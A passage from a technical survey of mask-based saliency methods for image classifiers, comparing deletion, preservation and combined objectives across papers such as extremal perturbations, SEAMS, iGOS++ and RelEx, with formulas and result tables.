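| Red small dots | 88.4 | 86.0 | 50 |

Wagner and colleagues prefer the 25% requirement because their masks are much finer than the experts' outlines. When both methods must meet a 50% requirement, FGVis does worse than the older method on three types of lesion but far better on the red dots, which often cover only a few pixels and are the earliest sign of the disease. The scores do not penalize extra marks, and the masks also highlighted blood vessels and the optic disc. Changes there can indicate disease too, but the experts had not outlined them.

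Replacing deleted pixels with grey works poorly in a mammogram because a grey or blurred patch might itself look like disease. Major and colleagues instead trained a second network on healthy scans to fill holes with plausible healthy tissue. They then search for a small, smooth region that, when filled this way, makes the classifier stop predicting a mass. They trained the classifier on 1,231 scans with masses and 2,000 healthy ones, and tested it on 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones.

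They first tested how the replacement tissue affected the classifier. On unaltered scans, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random scan with a mass above a random healthy one) was 0.89. This fell to 0.88 when they filled holes in healthy tissue and to 0.83 when they filled holes in the masses. The fill therefore affects the classifier mainly where it replaces diseased tissue. But 0.83 is still high, so either the fill left traces of the masses or the classifier also uses tissue elsewhere.

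The resulting masks covered 2% of the breast on average. Their centres lay 137 pixels from the centres of the masses that radiologists had marked, in scans of 576 by 448 pixels. For two widely used saliency maps, the distances were 144 to 200 pixels and 163 to 166 pixels, depending on the cut-off. The deletion masks were closer at every cut-off, though 137 pixels is still almost a quarter of the scan's height. Many of them lay along the edge of a mass, which Major and colleagues consider reasonable because the edge distinguishes a mass from normal tissue. If so, distance to the centre understates how well the masks matched what the classifier used.

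The search took 100 steps per scan. A follow-up paper, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), describes a network trained to produce such masks in one pass, at 75 per second. Under a lenient overlap requirement, the network located 45% of the marked masses, while neither of the two comparison methods located more than 30%.

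### When deletion finds only a part

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their masks to be "particularly competitive on localization and pointing", because deletion searches for a minimal part or a spurious correlation. They tested the masks anyway on about 50,000 images, suppressing the five highest-scoring classes together to try to cover more of each object. Boxes drawn from the masks were wrong in 43 to 44% of images, compared with about 39% for the best method. In a second test, the strongest point of the mask fell on the right kind of object 37% of the time, compared with 28% for always choosing the centre of the picture and 51% for the best method.

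Deletion can stop as soon as it has broken the classification. *FickleNet* (2019), a paper on outlining objects without hand-drawn outlines, raises this objection to a method that trains its maps by erasing regions to confuse the classifier. The map is meant to grow until it covers the whole object, but erasing only the most distinctive parts may be enough to confuse the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi's own failure cases include masks that cover only a small part of a vestment and of a passenger car.

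Defenders of deletion can reply that a mask covering only a small part of the object is correct, because the classifier's decision depended on that part. *Find it if You Can* (2020) indirectly supports this reply by attributing incomplete maps to the classifiers themselves, which need only the minimum evidence to recognize an object. *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017) recovers more of the object by erasing the region found so far, retraining the classifier on the erased images, and repeating until training fails. The later regions therefore show what a retrained network can learn to use, which may differ from what the original network used.

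The reply works when the classifier ignored the rest of the object, but it is weaker when the classifier needed several pieces of evidence together. In the earlier example with two required cues, deletion selected only B, even though the decision depended almost as much on A. A second search that must keep B would find A, so a single deletion mask is best read as showing one thing the prediction depended on.

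### Deletion in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies apply deletion to newer models, though often without optimizing a mask for deletion alone. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) optimizes masks for models that answer questions about pictures, with deletion as one half of a combined objective. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) uses deletion to test regions that people had marked as showing a photograph's composition. Removing these regions lowered a classifier's score much more than removing random regions of the same area. Some larger masks lowered the score even more but matched the human marks less well, so a drop is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the removed region.

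Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, use a greedy deletion search to label the regions a model's answer depends on. They divide a picture into about seven segments, replace each in turn with generated content, keep the replacement that most lowers support for the correct answer, and repeat until no replacement lowers it enough. They do this with two models and keep only the regions that both select. On 50 examples, the overlap with regions marked by people averaged 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of three models asked to mark the regions directly averaged 0.63. Training another model to attend to the selected regions raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 82.3% to 85.8%.

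However, their replacement content is not neutral. A model first lists what should appear in the gap to make the correct answer false, so the score can drop because of what the edit adds as well as what it removes. In counting questions, the search sometimes selected the background because the generator could put extra objects there. When the question was whether an object casts a shadow, the search could select the object but not the shadow.

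The search also ends without a mask if replacing one segment at a time never changes the answer, which can happen when the evidence is redundant. The search produced labels for about 40% of 5,000 examples. Part of the shortfall came from requiring both models to agree. In a trial on 100 examples, a majority vote among five models raised the number labelled from 45 to 71.

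## The case for keeping only enough evidence

Redundant evidence can prevent a deletion search from finding a mask, as happened to Jojic and colleagues, but it makes preservation easier because the search has to find only one sufficient piece. Anyone with access to the classifier can then check the result by replacing everything outside the selected region and reading the classifier's score.

A high score in this test is stronger evidence than a low score after a deletion. The score for "dog" can fall because the edit removed the dog, disrupted the network, or added something that looks like another class. A high score is much harder to reach by accident. Standard ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so if a picture gave the network no information and it spread its probability evenly, each class would score 0.001. If a small patch on a blurred background scores 0.9 for "seal",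 something in the edited picture supports "seal". Chang and colleagues preferred preservation for a related reason, because they found deletion easier to satisfy with artefacts. As with any mask, the result holds only for the replacement content used.

### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues call their fixed-area masks extremal perturbations. If $a$ is the fraction of the picture to be kept, the best mask is the one with the highest score:

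$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = aP} f_c(x_{\text{only}})$$

Here $P$ is the number of pixels. From a sweep over several areas, they take the smallest one whose region scores at least as high as the whole photograph:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(x_{\text{only}}) \ge f_c(x) \text{ for the mask } m_a\}$$

To keep the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalizes any difference from a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the ones make up the fraction $a$. The penalty is so heavy that the search can barely change the area to improve the score. Each search starts with the whole picture visible and runs for 1,600 iterations. The paper also defines a deletion version and a hybrid of the two, but uses preservation for most of its results.

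If the search were perfect, a single mask of area $a^*$ would show that no smaller region could reach the original score. In practice, Fong and colleagues usually test areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. A result of 20% therefore means that the search found no good enough mask at 10%, and the true minimum may lie anywhere between 10% and 20%.

Their main example is a photograph of a porcupine. Keeping only the best region covering about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than the whole photograph, so the other 85% was, on balance, lowering the score. Removing the region selected at about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the entire picture. Keeping almost the same region was enough to preserve the classification as removing it was to destroy it, as one would expect if the picture contains little redundant evidence.

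Other examples show what the network needs first. At 5% area, the mask for a banjo shows the fretboard and the mask for an elephant shows a tusk. In pictures of several impalas or spiders, the mask includes more of the animals as its area grows. Preservation can select more than one object here because the region has to match the full raw score, which may keep rising with each animal. It also selected both dogs when the threshold was the full score of 0.95.

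### Does more area always help?

Fong and colleagues also found that the score rises with the area of the mask in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They concluded that networks mostly combine evidence monotonically, meaning that more evidence does not lower the score.

The test is weaker than that figure suggests. It compares only areas below $a^*$, so it excludes cases like the porcupine, where restoring the rest of the picture lowers the score. If it used the six usual areas, an image with an $a^*$ of 5% or 10% would pass automatically, because it has no two smaller areas to compare. An image with an $a^*$ of 20% would need to pass only one comparison, between 5% and 10%. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show masks at the optimal area for 60 photographs in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. About a third of the photographs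 have an $a^*$ of 5% or 10%, and nearly half have one of 20%.

The masks for different areas also come from separate searches, so a larger region need not contain the smaller one. The result shows that the best region usually scores higher when it is allowed to be larger, but not that adding pixels to a given region never lowers the score. It is therefore compatible with Kelly and Chockler's ladybug image, whose label changed to "newt" when they restored a few more pixels.

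### The pointing game

The pointing game tests whether a mask's strongest point falls on the right kind of object. Fong and Vedaldi had already used this test for deletion masks. Extremal masks are nearly binary and have no single strongest point, so Fong and colleagues added together masks of four different areas and blurred the sum. The table gives the percentage of hits on two photo collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

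| Photographs and network | Extremal perturbations | Best other method | Always choosing the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, VGG16 | **88.0** | 86.9 | 69.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 88.9 | **90.7** | 69.6 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 51.5 | **54.2** | 27.8 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 56.5 | **58.5** | 27.8 |

The masks came first in only one of the four comparisons but were close to the best method in the others. Fong and Vedaldi's earlier deletion masks did much worse on COCO, but they used a different network and a different way of controlling the mask's size, so the objective may not explain the improvement. The game also scores masks on their agreement with human labels, and a mask can be correct without agreeing with them.

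### SEAMS: matching the original output

Fong and colleagues look for the highest possible score. SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, instead looks for a region that reproduces the network's original output. It works as follows:

1. Run the original picture through the network and record the output to be preserved, $g(x)$.
2. Build four edited pictures that keep the selected region and fill the rest with the method's blend of blurred and distorted copies. The distortions include rotation, swirling and false colours, and they change in every round.
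3. Slightly rotate, crop, blur or recolour each edited picture, so that the region has to work under ordinary variations.
4. Measure how far each output is from the recorded one, add a penalty for the size of the mask, and adjust the mask to reduce the total.

The loss is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4} \lVert g(\tilde{x}_d) - g(x) \rVert^2 + 2\alpha$$

where $\tilde{x}_d$ is one of the four edited pictures and $\alpha$ is the mask's budget, roughly its average value. The search adjusts the budget along with the mask, starting from 0.25.

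Squared error penalizes a score that is too high as well as one that is too low. The 15% region of the porcupine is a success for an extremal perturbation, but this loss would count its extra score as an error. Squaring also keeps the penalty for small drops in score low. If the output is a probability, a drop of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, the same as enlarging the mask by half a percent of the picture. The search will therefore favor a smaller mask even if the score drops slightly.

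Matching the output also lets SEAMS explain more than class scores. It can preserve the probability of any class, a vision transformer's summary vector for the whole picture, or the vectors for all the picture's patches. A deletion objective has no obvious target for such vectors, because they can change in countless ways, none of which corresponds to a low score.

The choice of output changes the mask. A small vision transformer gave one photograph of an ice-cream sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The "ice cream" mask covered the white scoop and the "chocolate sauce" mask covered the brown drizzle, each with a budget of about 1.5% of the picture. A mask that preserved the summary vector covered both, with a budget of 10.5%.

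Trędowicz and colleagues used SEAMS with the same settings on several vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, changing only the output to be preserved. They also applied it to retinal photographs of premature babies, where the masks followed blood vessels and the edge of the area those vessels had reached. Computing a mask takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

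### Why SEAMS asks for sufficiency

Many saliency methods use gradients to find pixels where a tiny change would alter the output. Trędowicz and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity from sufficiency. In a basket of strawberries, every strawberry may affect the score, so a sensitivity map highlights them all, whereas SEAMS tends to select one or a few. They show 14 such scenes and regard the partial masks as a result of asking what evidence is sufficient, rather than a fault.

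Another test of the distinction used an adversarial attack that could alter only the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest. On one vision transformer, an attack of fixed strength succeeded on 85% of images with the pixels from SEAMS, and on 90 to 99% with those from five other methods. On a second transformer, SEAMS tied for the lowest rate, at 56.5%. This suggests that the pixels SEAMS selects are not simply the most sensitive ones, though the differences are modest. SEAMS also does well on several standard benchmarks, some of which reward the property it optimizes.

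The results depended heavily on what replaced the rest of the picture. Across ten photographs, masks made to preserve the class probability gave an average probability of 0.93 when the fill was a blurred copy, but only 0.68 when it was plain grey. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability dropped from 0.93 to 0.34. The loss partly explains this, because it caps the distorted copy's share of each pixel at $\alpha$, so with a budget of 1.5% the fill is almost entirely blur. Trędowicz and colleagues say the gap measures how much a mask relies on the coarse colours and shapes that survive blurring, and is not a defect of the optimization. Still, the spaniel mask shows a region that was enough with a blurred view of its surroundings but not alone.

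### Sufficient regions for segmentation

A segmentation network outlines objects by assigning a class to every pixel. To produce an object's outline, it may need only part of the object, or it may also need pixels outside it. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, look for the minimally sufficient region in two stages. They first keep only the pixels that the network assigned to the object and set the rest to zero. If the new outline doesn't match the original closely enough, they expand the region step by step until it does. They then use gradient descent to remove pixels the network doesn't need to reproduce the outline.

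The match is a Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 when they are identical. The first stage requires a score above 0.9. The table shows the results after the second stage.

| Images | Size of the region relative to the object | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes of clothing items | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Abdominal CT scans (U-Net network) | 11.4 | 0.80 |

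In photographs, the network needed about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains, mostly along its edges. In CT scans, it needed more than eleven times the area of the organ, perhaps because organs resemble the tissue around them. Pruning brought the average match below 0.9 on both, so the final regions are less strictly "sufficient" than those from the first stage. The edit itself is also open to doubt in the photographs, because a region that starts as the object's silhouette on a blank background may reveal the outline the network is supposed to detect.

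### Regions that people can't recognize

A sufficient region can be accurate and still tell a person very little, like the fragment of a seal's face that Dabkowski and Gal found. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to the classifier. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, were enough for 99% confidence. When four people tried to classify pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels, they were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

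On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of those pixels were outside the object. The region for "pizza" followed the plate and the table, and the region for "traffic light" was sky.

Carter and colleagues respond that a method that describes such a network faithfully should return these regions, and that a method biased towards recognizable ones could mislead its users. They also argue that the dots are real patterns in the data. They trained new networks on only the 5% subsets, and these networks classified the corresponding subsets of test pictures almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole pictures. This is weaker support than it appears, because the dots were selected to support a trained network's prediction, and their positions could reveal that prediction. When Carter and colleagues tested one network's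 subsets on other networks trained on whole pictures, accuracy fell from 95% to between 26 and 29%.

The sufficient subsets are strange partly because the search considers single pixels and can leave scattered dots that a smooth mask could not select. The network also contributes to the strangeness. When Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks, the subsets became larger, as one would expect if each network relied on different patterns.

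Small regions are also common in newer networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They ranked the pixels by estimated influence and added them to a blank picture until the original label returned. The regions averaged 25% of the picture for an older Inception network and about 5% for the largest ConvNeXt and transformer models. They suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting. They also point out that a network can have such a small region only if it still works on almost entirely blank pictures, so the region's size partly measures how well the network tolerates having the rest of the picture blanked out.

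The strictness of the test matters as well. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient regions, which only have to restore the label, average about 4% of the picture. When they also require the region to be necessary and to match the original confidence, the average rises to about 53%. (The two requirements came together, so the figures do not show how much of the increase is due to confidence alone.)

### One region among several

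Covert and colleagues raised the other objection, which is about correlated groups. If the mask shows only one of two dogs, a person can't tell whether the other dog had no effect on the classifier's output or just wasn't necessary for it.

A search can produce similar masks each time it is repeated and still miss other sufficient regions. Trędowicz and colleagues repeated their search five times with different random distortions, and the class-probability masks for the same network overlapped by about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Masks for a transformer and a ConvNeXt overlapped by only 0.13, so the choice of region depends much more on the network than on chance. But every search began from the same uniform mask, so all of them could have settled on one region and missed another that was equally sufficient.

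An area sweep partly answers both objections. It shows what the best mask contains at each larger size and how much of the original score that mask recovers, which puts a tiny region in context. It also distinguishes pictures that a single minimal mask might make look alike. In Fong and colleagues' supplement, a mousetrap needed 5% of the picture, brain coral needed 60%, and a vulture needed 80%.

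But a sweep gives only one mask at each area, so a second sufficient region may not appear until the area is large enough for both. It may never appear if the sweep stops once the first region reaches the threshold. Showing several sufficient regions together, as Shitole and colleagues propose, avoids this problem.

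## The case for combining both objectives

A preservation mask does not show whether the rest of the image would also be enough to keep the model's score high, and the region found by a deletion mask may not be enough on its own. A combined objective is used to find a single region for which the score stays high when only that region is visible and drops sharply when it is removed.

The invented scores for two cues show why this is attractive. The table puts the masks that each objective selected through both tests.

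| Evidence | Objective | Region it selects | Score of it alone | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Deletion | Both cues | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Redundant | Preservation | A | 0.92 | **0.90** |
| Jointly required | Deletion | B | **0.08** | 0.05 |
| Jointly required | Preservation | Both cues | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Each objective passes both tests in one case and fails one test (in bold) in the other. Someone explaining a photograph doesn't know in advance which kind of evidence it contains, and it may contain both. A combined loss selects both cues, so its mask supports the same two statements whichever kind of evidence is present.

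Combining the objectives can also make the search easier. With the redundant cues, a deletion search that starts from an empty mask stalls, and with the jointly required cues a preservation search does. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mask values over the two cues, and interpolate between the four known scores as before. Without the size penalty, the combined loss $f_c(x_{\text{without}}) - f_c(x_{\text{only}})$ is then

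$$\text{redundant:}\quad 0.95 - 0.97a - 0.93b \qquad\qquad \text{jointly required:}\quad 0.95 - 0.92a - 0.98b$$

The terms in $ab$, which caused the stalling, appear in both scores and cancel. Selecting more of either cue now lowers the loss at a steady rate of more than 0.9, which outweighs the size penalty of 0.1, so the search reaches both cues from any starting mask. The cancellation works for any number of cues that interact only in pairs. It generally fails when three or more interact, so the search can still stall on a real network.

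Combining the objectives makes the mask larger, because a region that passes both tests must be at least as large as the bigger of the SSR and the SDR.

### A loss with four terms

Dabkowski and Gal built the first of the combined losses described here. With their published weights, it is

$$L(m) = 10\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + 0.001\,\mathrm{A}(m) - \log f_c(x_{\text{only}}) + 5\, f_c(x_{\text{without}})^{0.3}$$

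$\mathrm{TV}(m)$ is the smoothness penalty, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $\mathrm{A}(m)$ is the average mask value. The other two terms are the preservation and deletion tests, with the score expressed as a probability.

The logarithm makes a failure to preserve very costly. The preservation term is only 0.1 when the region scores 0.90 alone, but it is 4.6 when the region scores 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The exponent on the deletion term has a different purpose, which is to keep the search working after the score is already low:

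| Score without the region | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion term with exponent 1 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Deletion term with exponent 0.3 | 4.84 | 4.06 | 2.51 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

Lowering the score from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 1.25 with the exponent, compared with 0.45 without it, so the optimization more strongly favors masks that remove the last traces of evidence.

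In the two-dog example, the preservation and deletion terms add up to 4.95 for a mask over one dog and 2.09 for a mask over both. Nearly all of the difference comes from the deletion term, because one dog already preserves the score well.

The printed weight on mask size is far too low to keep a mask small. The average mask value can't exceed 1, so selecting the whole picture would add only 0.001 to the loss. Yet the published masks fit their objects closely, so the code probably scaled the terms differently from the formula.

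### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet images to produce masks with a low value of this loss. They argued that minimizing the loss separately for each image takes more than a hundred iterations and overfits the mask to that image, which then requires heavy smoothing.

This masking network takes a picture and the name of a class. A ResNet-50 with fixed weights first turns the picture into coarse features. A filter then weakens the features at places that don't match the requested class, and the remaining layers build a detailed mask from what is left. During training, the replacement content switched at random between a blurred copy of the picture and a random colour with added noise, each used half the time, so the network could not adapt its masks to one kind of edit.

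When trained with correct labels alone, the network learned to ignore the requested class and mask whatever object dominated the picture. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and applied only the size penalty in those cases. The network could then reduce the loss only by producing an empty mask, so it had to learn whether the requested class was present. In one of their examples, the network produced no mask when given the class "Irish setter" and a picture without one.

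Once trained, the network doesn't use the classifier. It only predicts which region would pass both tests, so anyone relying on a particular mask should still run the two edited pictures through the classifier.

To test the masks, Dabkowski and Gal drew the tightest box around each one and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with a hand-drawn box around the object. The error rate was 36.7% for masks explaining ResNet-50. For GoogLeNet it was 36.9%, lower than for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks (43.1%) or any other method in the comparison. A network trained on hand-drawn boxes had an error rate of 34.3%.

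We can't tell from this comparison how much the combined objective contributed, because Dabkowski and Gal's method also differs from Fong and Vedaldi's in its trained network and its varied replacement content. Any of these three differences could have improved the boxes.

### What each term contributes

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, separated these influences. They wrote a general loss that covers deletion, preservation and the combination:

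$$\lambda_{\text{out}} L_{\text{out}}(x_{\text{without}}) + \lambda_{\text{in}} L_{\text{in}}(x_{\text{only}}) + R(m)$$

$R(m)$ penalizes the mask's size and roughness. Setting $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ to zero leaves a deletion objective, and setting $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ to zero leaves a preservation objective. The combined objective sets both weights to 0.5. As in Dabkowski and Gal's work, a trained network produces the masks, but here the network is not given the target class.

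Two versions of the deletion term were tried. One lowers the probability of the correct class. The other raises the entropy of the classifier's output, which is highest when every class has the same probability. The entropy version is stricter, because a picture that the classifier confidently assigns to another class would satisfy only the first version.

Masks were also trained in two settings. In one, the classifier stayed fixed. In the other, it was trained further on masked pictures, and a pool of 30 saved versions of it was used. The table gives the localization error in percent.

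| Setting | Best single objective | Preservation plus lower class probability | Preservation plus higher entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 39.7 | 38.0 | **35.7** |
| Pool of classifiers | 34.0 | 33.8 | **33.4** |

Combining both objectives worked best in both settings, by four points with a fixed classifier but only 0.6 with the pool. The fixed setting matters more for explaining a particular network. Phang and colleagues point out that the pool identifies regions that any of many classifiers might use, which may not suit that purpose. They also report that each of the two deletion terms did very poorly alone with a fixed classifier, while preservation did about as well as with the pool.

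The case is slightly weaker because part of the gain may come from better control of mask size. Phang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every configuration, and the combined versions had more settings to adjust because each objective had its own size penalty. They found it "highly beneficial" to tune these penalties separately.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On a test that compares masks with hand-drawn outlines pixel by pixel, a single-objective model scored highest among these models, at 64.2, while the best combined model scored 60.9. Phang and colleagues had chosen their settings to minimize localization error, which may have favored masks with accurate bounding boxes over masks with accurate pixels.

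The size penalty for preservation applies only while the classifier recognizes the selected region, and the size penalty for deletion applies only while it misclassifies the rest of the image. The mask therefore doesn't shrink until it meets one of these conditions. With a fixed classifier, the best weights were 1 for the preservation penalty and 10 for the deletion penalty.

Several additions that other papers had recommended made little difference. For example, filling masked regions with generated content did not greatly improve localization. The masking network also needed few training images. In the pool setting, training on ten examples per class gave an error of 38.5%, compared with 35.8% for the fully trained version.

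### Equal weights at a fixed area

Fong and colleagues avoid the size penalty altogether. Their hybrid objective compares masks of the same area $a$ and selects the one with the largest difference between the two scores:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = aP} \; f_c(x_{\text{only}}) - f_c(x_{\text{without}})$$

Both scores are raw outputs for the same class, so they share a unit and the formula needs no weights to convert one into the other. Equal weighting is still a choice, since it counts a point gained inside the region the same as a point lost outside it. A mask could do very well on one test, fail the other and still get the highest combined score. Reporting the two scores separately would show when this happens.

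The paper offers little evidence about how well the hybrid works. It uses the hybrid to test whether the masks depend on what the network has learned. Fong and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and the masks changed substantially, as they should. Any method whose masks don't depend on the network would fail this test, but passing it doesn't show that the hybrid is better than either objective alone.

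### Two masks merged into one

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that masks from I-GOS, the deletion method by Qi and colleagues, tended to break the features a network uses without covering all of them. Removing the selected region lowered the score, but the region often scored poorly alone, and the problem grew with mask resolution. The same team's next method, *iGOS++* (2020), therefore adds a preservation objective.

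According to the paper, adding a preservation term to the loss for a single mask gave worse results than either objective alone, although its scores show this only for masks of 28 by 28 cells. The two-cue calculation above, in which simple addition made the search easy, may therefore not carry over to real networks. In a real network, many small regions interact at once, and fine masks can change the score in ways that the calculation's four known scores don't capture.

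*iGOS++* instead optimizes one mask for deletion, $d$, and another for preservation, $p$, and merges them into a third, $u$:

$$u = 1 - (1-d) \odot (1-p)$$

Write $x_{\text{only}}(p)$ for the picture that shows only the region in $p$, and likewise for the others. The loss is

$$f_c(x_{\text{without}}(d)) - f_c(x_{\text{only}}(p)) + f_c(x_{\text{without}}(u)) - f_c(x_{\text{only}}(u)) + R(u)$$

The first two terms give each mask its own task. The next two require the merged mask to pass both tests, and $R(u)$ penalizes its size and roughness.

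In the original notation, 1 marks a pixel that stays in the picture, and the method merges the masks by multiplying them. The result selects the union of the two masks' selected regions, because a pixel stays only if both masks keep it. In both two-cue examples, one of the objectives already selects both cues, so the union contains both.

*iGOS++* also changes the smoothness penalty. An ordinary penalty treats all jumps between neighbouring mask values alike. The new one penalizes a jump less where the picture changes colour, so the edge of a mask can follow the edge of an object, while scattered specks within an even surface are still penalized heavily. The method also adds new random noise to the picture at each step of the gradient calculation, which makes the mask less likely to depend on a fine pattern.

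The insertion metric rose at every resolution:

| Mask resolution | I-GOS (deletion only) | *iGOS++* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.663 | 0.733 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.585 | 0.726 |

I-GOS's insertion score falls as the mask becomes finer, whereas iGOS++'s hardly changes. The combined method can therefore show more detail with almost no loss in insertion score. Some improvement was to be expected, because the insertion metric measures much the same thing that the new preservation terms optimize. The new smoothness penalty may also account for part of the improvement.

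Combining the objectives did not improve every result. At 7 by 7, the deletion metric worsened from 0.161 to 0.181. A mask optimized for both objectives can perform somewhat worse on one of them.

### Printed letters on chest X-rays

The same team applied *iGOS++* to a network trained on more than 10,000 images to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In some images, the mask fell on characters printed in the corner. When the team blurred everything in an image except a printed character, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data significantly improved the network's performance on new images.

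Grad-CAM, whose maps are much coarser, had highlighted only the general area of the chest. The case is therefore a good argument for detailed masks, which *iGOS++* could produce because its insertion score remains good at high resolution.

The COVID-19 case is a weaker argument for combining the objectives. The decisive check was a preservation test, since it showed that the character was enough for the diagnosis, and a preservation mask might have found the character too. A deletion test would show whether the network would still diagnose COVID-19 in the same patients from their lungs alone. The reported check does not show this, but the improvement after the cleanup suggests that the characters had been interfering with what the network learned.

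### Adding a loss on the background

Lim and colleagues began with preservation and added deletion afterwards. Their method, RelEx, looks for a region that keeps the label not only in the original picture but also in 100 copies with random noise. They recognized that this objective would tend to select only one of the two dogs in their example. To draw the mask towards the second dog as well, they added a loss on everything outside the selected region:

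$$-\frac{1}{100}\sum_i \log f_c(m \odot x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_i \log\bigl(1 - f_c((1-m) \odot x_i)\bigr) \;+\; 0.0001\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the noisy copies, and the method replaces removed pixels with zeros. The search sets a separate value for every pixel and takes about 17 seconds per picture.

The added term is 2.30 when the rest of the picture scores 0.9, but only 0.11 at a score of 0.1 and 0.01 at a score of 0.01. It strongly penalizes leaving a whole dog in view, but changes little once the score is low. Dabkowski and Gal's term still rewards removing faint traces, so their loss should tend to produce larger masks when the evidence fades gradually at the edges of an object.

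Lim and colleagues did not test RelEx without the added term, so its effect is unknown. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, RelEx had the best score for deletion, 0.057 compared with 0.064 for Wagner and colleagues' FGVis. The paper also claims the best score for preservation, but its own results put Grad-CAM well ahead, at 0.565 compared with 0.409. (Higher is better for preservation, which here means removing the least salient pixels first.)

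The paper combines the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is high only if a method does well on both. The harmonic mean of these averages is 0.57 for RelEx and 0.69 for Grad-CAM, which doesn't optimize either objective.

On adversarial images, RelEx's masks recovered the original class almost every time, even under attacks that defeated every other method in the comparison. But another experiment raises doubts about what such a recovery means. Lim and colleagues took CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class and generated a mask for each of the ten classes. In all ten cases, the selected pixels scored close to 1 for the class the mask targeted.

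They conclude that RelEx can extract evidence for any class as long as the picture contains that evidence. Pictures of one kind of object seem unlikely to contain convincing evidence for nine others. A mask that can dim each pixel separately may instead be able to create the evidence. The loss on the background doesn't prevent this, because it starts low for any class that the whole picture doesn't support.

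### The designs side by side

| Design | Test of the selected region | Test of the rest | Weights (region : rest) | Masks | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | High log-probability | Low probability, raised to the power 0.3 | 1 : 5 | One, from a trained network | Penalty on the average mask value |
| Fong and colleagues, hybrid | High raw score | Low raw score | 1 : 1 | One per search | Fixed area |
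| Phang and colleagues, best version | High log-probability | High entropy | 0.5 : 0.5 | One, from a trained network | A separate penalty for each test, active once the mask passes it |
| *iGOS++* | High score | Low score | 1 : 1 | Two, merged into their union | Penalty on the merged mask |
| Lim and colleagues | High log-probability on noisy copies | Low probability on noisy copies | 1 : 1 | One per search | Penalty on the sum of mask values |

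Equal weights have different effects in different rows. A drop in the remaining score from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.4 if the loss uses the probability itself, by 0.8 in Dabkowski and Gal's version and by 1.6 in Lim and colleagues'. Two combined masks for the same picture can therefore differ because their losses balance deletion and preservation differently.

The best evidence for combining the objectives comes from Phang and colleagues, who varied the objective while keeping the rest of the method largely the same. Their results and those for *iGOS++* come from convolutional networks that were standard between 2015 and 2020.

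*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* has since adapted the combined objective of *iGOS++* to newer models. Kelly and Chockler's 2025 search imposes both tests as strict conditions instead of adding them up in a loss, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on the other.

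## Which objective is easier to satisfy with artefacts

A mask can pass a deletion or preservation test without marking any real evidence, because the edit adds edges, flat patches and fine patterns that can change the class score by themselves. Such a mask is an artefact. Researchers disagree about which objective is more prone to artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi compared the two by eye in 2017 and preferred deletion, partly because they thought preservation might need artefacts to raise a low score. A year later, Chang and colleagues also compared the two by eye and reached the opposite conclusion.

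### FIDO's comparison of the two objectives

FIDO, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the selected region, starting at 0.5. Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of on-or-off masks from these probabilities.
2. Fill the removed part of each picture with CA-GAN, a generative model that continues the surrounding texture.
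3. Run the filled pictures through the classifier and average the loss.
4. Adjust the probabilities to lower the loss.

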